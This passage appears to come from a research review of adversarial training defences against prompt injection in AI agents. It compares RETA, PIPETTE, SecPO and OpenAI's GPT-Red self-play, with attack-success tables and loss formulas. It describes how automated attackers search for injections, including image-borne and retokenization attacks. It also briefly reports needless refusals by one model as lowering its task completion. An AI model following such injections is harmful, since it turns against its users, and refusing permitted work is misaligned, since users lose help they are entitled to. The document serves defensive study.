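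RETA, a defence proposed by He and colleagues, rewards the attacker for new strategies and trains the model to reason, before each action, about whether that action follows from the user's request. The evidence is clearer for the second change. With the training attacks unchanged, adding the reasoning step cut the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%, and the number of cases in which an adaptive search succeeded from 16 to 11. To test the first change, the researchers divided an attacker's training into five phases and trained a fresh model on the attacks from each. With the variety reward, the success rate of an unseen attack fell from 50% in the first phase to 20% in the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. Most of the fall with the reward was therefore due to the higher starting rate, and the two rates differed by only five percentage points in the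 last phase.

The full defence did better than either part alone in these trials. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the average success rate was 2.9% on one small model and 3.8% on the other.

### A comparison on forty cases

In November 2026 the same group made a more direct comparison in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 agent tasks and trained models on each tool's successful attacks. They then tested the models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three attacks that neither tool had supplied, and reported the worst result of the three. PISmith looked like the better source of training data because it broke 68.75% of the tasks on Qwen3-4B, about twice as many as RL-Hammer, and collected 7,132 attacks to RL-Hammer's 4,282.

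The table shows in how many of the 40 cases the most effective attack succeeded. In imitation training, the model learns to copy the actions that the undefended model took when there was no attack. In RL training, it earns a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The last column shows results for the group's own attacker, PIPETTE-Red.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
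|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four setups, but only the first gap, 19 against 11, is large. Even that gap falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in a simple comparison of two proportions. The other gaps are only one or two cases, and one of them favours the larger collection. On Llama, the two collections were also almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the researchers chose tasks that simple attacks had already broken on an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates are higher than ordinary use would produce. The results are good evidence that adding attacks need not improve a defence, but only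 weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

PIPETTE-Red's figures point the same way. It collected the most attacks of all, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and gave the best defence in every row. What set it apart was a reward for unfamiliar strategies. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it redirects the agent. The system turns these descriptions into vectors and learns a small dictionary of recurring components from them. Another language model then scores how fully the dictionary explains a new attack, from 0 to 1, and the attacker receives

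$$r_{\text{coverage}}=\mathbf 1[\text{attack succeeds}]\,\times\,(1-\text{explanation score}).$$

A reworded copy of a known strategy earns almost nothing, and so does a strange text that fails.

He and colleagues used the same score as a rough measure of coverage, testing how well each tool's strategies explained a family of attacks that none of the tools had used. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. This fits the explanation that the first two tools kept finding the same weaknesses. But the tools also differed in how many attacks were collected and how they sampled them, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

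Attack success can also be low because the agent gives up on its tasks. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%. PIPETTE's own training procedure is designed to prevent this by giving feedback on single tokens. It compares how likely the model would have been to write each token if told to ignore the injection and if told to obey it, then rewards tokens that are more likely under the first instruction. Llama trained this way completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks.

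### A new search for every example

SecPO, from October 2026, replaces the RL-trained attacker with a new search for each training example. The search starts from one of Meta-SecAlign's fixed injections. In each round, an outside language model writes eight new versions of the injection, the model in training responds to each, and a judge model scores how far each response followed the injection. The search keeps the best version and passes the judge's comments to the outside model for the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 tries, training uses the strongest injection found.

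This has the same structure as PGD training. With 19,157 training examples, it takes about 4.6 million tries. Running the searches for a batch in parallel made this feasible, and training Llama-3.1-8B took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. Chen and colleagues also tried perturbing embeddings, which takes less compute, but found it ineffective against prompt injection.

They changed the loss as well. For a desired answer y⁺ and an unwanted answer y⁻, let G be the desired answer's lead under a model π given input x:

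$$G(\pi,x)=\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi(y^-\mid x).$$

Let x be the clean input, x′ the same input with an injection, π₀ the undefended model and π_θ the model in training. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,G(\pi_\theta,x')-G(\pi_0,x')\,]\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the trained model's lead on the injected input exceeds the undefended model's lead on that same input. But the undefended model often obeys injections, which makes its lead negative and easy to beat. SecPO changes one term, and measures the undefended model's lead on the clean input instead:

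$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,G(\pi_\theta,x')-G(\pi_0,x)\,]\big).$$

The reasoning behind this starts from an ideal model that ignores every injection and otherwise behaves exactly like the undefended model. No such model exists, but it would respond to an injected input as the undefended model responds to the same input without the injection, and that response is available during training.

On any single example, both losses push the weights in the same direction and differ only in how hard they push. Suppose β is 0.1, as in SecPO, and the undefended model's lead is 60 on the clean input and −40 on the injected one. Training has so far raised the lead on the injected input to 20. Under DPO, the bracket is 20 − (−40) = 60, and the push has fallen to about 0.2% of its full strength. Under SecPO, the bracket is 20 − 60 = −40, and the push is still at 98%. SecPO therefore keeps training the model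 on examples where the injection had a large effect on the undefended model, after DPO has almost stopped.

### What the search and the loss each contributed

The table gives attack success rates from Chen and colleagues, who tested each model on 1,024 single-turn tasks. Genetic search and TAP use a language model to rewrite injections, with up to 800 tries per case. PISmith trains a new attacker against each defended model, then gets ten tries per case. SecPO's training used none of these three methods.

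| Model and attack | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | Search added | Search and new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, genetic | 100% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TAP | 100% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 100% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

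Fixed templates would have hidden nearly all of this. They succeeded 1.8% of the time against Meta-SecAlign on Llama and 1.4% against SecPO.

On Llama, the search lowered attack success rates by 53 to 72 percentage points. Adding the new loss lowered them by another 17 to 20 points, which cut the remaining successes by more than half. Because the comparison adds the loss second, it measures the loss's effect when the training attacks are already strong, which may differ from its effect when they are weak.

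For the Qwen rows, Chen and colleagues saved compute by reusing the injections found while training Llama instead of running a new search. Under the genetic attack, the reused injections lowered the success rate by 33 points, and the loss function lowered it by a further 48. A good loss function can apparently make up for training on attacks found against a different model. Swapping only the injections also cut the genetic attack's success rate from 86.7% to 34.4% under SecOPD, an unrelated training method.

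Average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following hardly changed, rising from 46.9% to 47.5% on Llama and from 88.9% to 89.1% on Qwen.

The protection also extended to agent tasks, although the training data contained none. With 800 tries at each of 80 AgentDojo cases, the genetic attack succeeded in 63 against Meta-SecAlign and seven against SecPO, both on Qwen3.6-27B. Seven of 80 is consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 17%. Against PIPETTE's version of the same model, a genetic attack succeeded in two of 40 AgentDojo cases, but that attack had 248 tries and a much smaller attacking model. Differences in attacker strength make it risky to compare figures across papers. Against Meta-SecAlign on Llama-3.1-8B, the genetic attack succeeded in 12.5% of cases in PIPETTE's tests and 89.1% in SecPO's. In PIPETTE's tests, it succeeded in only 17.5% of cases even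 against the undefended Llama, perhaps because such a small model seldom completes the several steps that an attacker's task requires.

### Why one search method was enough here

SecPO trained on attacks from one search method and resisted three others, while training on RL-Hammer's and PISmith's attacks gave less consistent protection. The similarity of the four search methods may partly explain SecPO's result. Genetic search and TAP differ from the training search mainly in how they choose which candidates to rewrite. All four methods use language models to write fluent text, insert it in the same untrusted part of the input, and aim for a visible response to an inserted request. In image terms, they are different ways of searching one perturbation set, so the result is closer to resisting a longer PGD attack than to resisting an attack under a new norm.

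SecPO's search also differs in that it attacks a model that is still being trained. RL-Hammer and PISmith attacked a frozen copy of the model, so a strategy that worked at the start was still rewarded at the end. In SecPO, a strategy stops working once the model has learned to resist it, so the search has to find another. The search also has no weights of its own, so training can't make it favour one strategy. This may explain why the saved injections were also useful for Qwen, since a collection built up against a changing model should contain the strategies that worked at each stage. Scoring SecPO's 19,157 injections for strategy coverage, as PIPETTE does, would test this explanation directly.

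The loss may also help the defense transfer to new attacks, because it ties the response to the clean input instead of to any feature of the attack. In the most surprising test, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen only on text injections, then ran an adaptive attack that writes instructions onto pictures. With 1,600 tries, the attack never succeeded for any of three goals, but it succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. A change of attack method alone would not explain this result, because the training set contained no pictures.

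Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, studied a much narrower attack and also found that transfer depends on the training objective. A language model normally splits a text into tokens in one standard way, but many other splits spell the same text, and some of them make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. A designer can therefore specify the set of perturbations exactly and be sure that none of them changes the meaning, which is rare for text. Training models to behave the same way however the prompt was split improved resistance to such attacks in three model families but somewhat reduced accuracy. Protection against a different attack, which appends a string to the prompt, appeared on all three models only when training matched the model's internal state at the last position of the prompt. The results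 also depended on the training prompts. Training on harmless prompts alone reduced the success rate of the splitting attack on OLMo-2-7B only from 40.0% to 31.5%.

SecPO still depends on choices made in advance. The agent must know which parts of its input are untrusted, and in the training data the right response to an injection is always to ignore it. That rule does not cover a user who wants the agent to follow directions in a document. Of 1,838 fixed attacks in another set of agent tasks, 140 succeeded, often by presenting the attacker's request as a necessary part of the user's task. In 75 of the 140, the agent also finished what the user had asked for, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

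### Self-play at OpenAI

Large developers can afford to train an attacker and a defender together. In July 2026, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, described OpenAI's version, in which each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks an agent task, a defending model, a place where the attacker may write, and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking private data.
2. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, looks at what happened, and revises the draft as often as its budget allows.
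3. Automatic checks reject a final attack that breaks the rules, and the attacker then earns nothing.
4. The system inserts a valid attack into the task, and the defender carries on from that point.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In smaller trials, the attacker repeatedly found new strategies that raised its success rate, which fell again as the defender learned to resist them. These defenders improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against an attacker that did not learn.

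When Wallace and colleagues used a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, even though the defender kept changing. This weakens the idea that SecPO's changing model alone explains its success, and it makes the fresh start for each example look more important. OpenAI therefore trained the attacker against many defenders, including some that were already robust to different kinds of attack. A strategy that beats one defender may fail on the next, so the attacker has to look for each model's particular weakness. In a trial with nine frozen defenders, attacks found against one often failed on the others. Ensemble adversarial training for images also used several models, but it used the extra models to generate attacks rather than as targets.

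OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it with roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models, which made it the largest published safety training run of its kind. It then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6. The tests of that model differ a good deal in difficulty:

- **Unfamiliar settings and stronger attacks.** GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks, and the stronger half was kept for testing. OpenAI also held back one dataset from each area of use and the whole area of coding agents. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks. Errors in the scoring put a perfect result out of reach.
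- **New attacks by GPT-Red.** In scenarios from a 2025 public competition, with GPT-Red free to test its attacks on the model, the average success rate was below 4%.
- **Attacks by people.** GPT-5.6 resisted every attack that human entrants had written for that competition, once the researchers had corrected one scoring error.
- **Direct attacks in a chat.** On one hard class of GPT-Red's attacks, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

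The perfect score came on the easiest of these tests, because the human attacks were static and written against earlier models. GPT-Red can adapt to GPT-5.6, but it also produced the training attacks, and models have often resisted the attack they trained on while failing against others. SecPO's test addresses that problem more directly, because PISmith trained a new attacker against each finished model. The best evidence that GPT-5.6 learned something general comes from the held-out settings, where it did worst.

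GPT-Red finds its own attack strategies, but OpenAI's designers set its goals and limit where it can write. It may change one tool result or a few unprotected files, usually at a place fixed beforehand. These limits keep the attacks realistic, but training against GPT-Red therefore gives little evidence of robustness to an attacker who can write elsewhere, or in several places over a long task. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red has been trained less on images, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks.

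### Results from Google and Anthropic

Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon gives evidence that adaptive tests can miss attacks that work. According to Damianakis and Psounis, an adaptive attacker with 150 tries failed in 60% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in only 36% when Google restricted it to a single type of attack. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same attacks, so its search had missed them. Google now rewards its attacking system for new techniques instead of new wordings, a remedy also used in RETA and PIPETTE.

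Damianakis and Psounis also found that a higher success rate can come with less variety. Their tool tries every technique in a published catalogue of 34. Against Qwen3.6-35B, it broke 67% of scenarios when it kept refining one good starting attack, but its successes used only 20 of the techniques. Working through the whole catalogue broke 43% of scenarios and used 31 techniques. Someone who chose training attacks by success rate alone would pick those from the first method and miss at least eleven techniques known to work.

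Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted attacks much better. None of four adaptive attackers succeeded in more than six of 97 AgentDojo scenarios, and a fixed template succeeded in four. Damianakis and Psounis used one open model to write and judge their own tool's attacks, so a stronger attacking model might find more that succeed.

A low attack success rate is a poor measure of how useful an agent remains. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of attack-free tasks that required the agent to act on what it read. GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, and the far smaller Qwen3.6-27B, with no defence, completed 71.7%. Needless refusals accounted for much of Opus's shortfall.

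According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that training early versions to recognise injections in tool results made them more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted into the conversation. The model may have learned to distrust tool results and to trust everything in the user's message. SecPO's protection spread from text to pictures, but the pictures were still marked as untrusted data. Pasted text is part of the user's message, so an agent that judges text by its position can't tell which words are the user's own.
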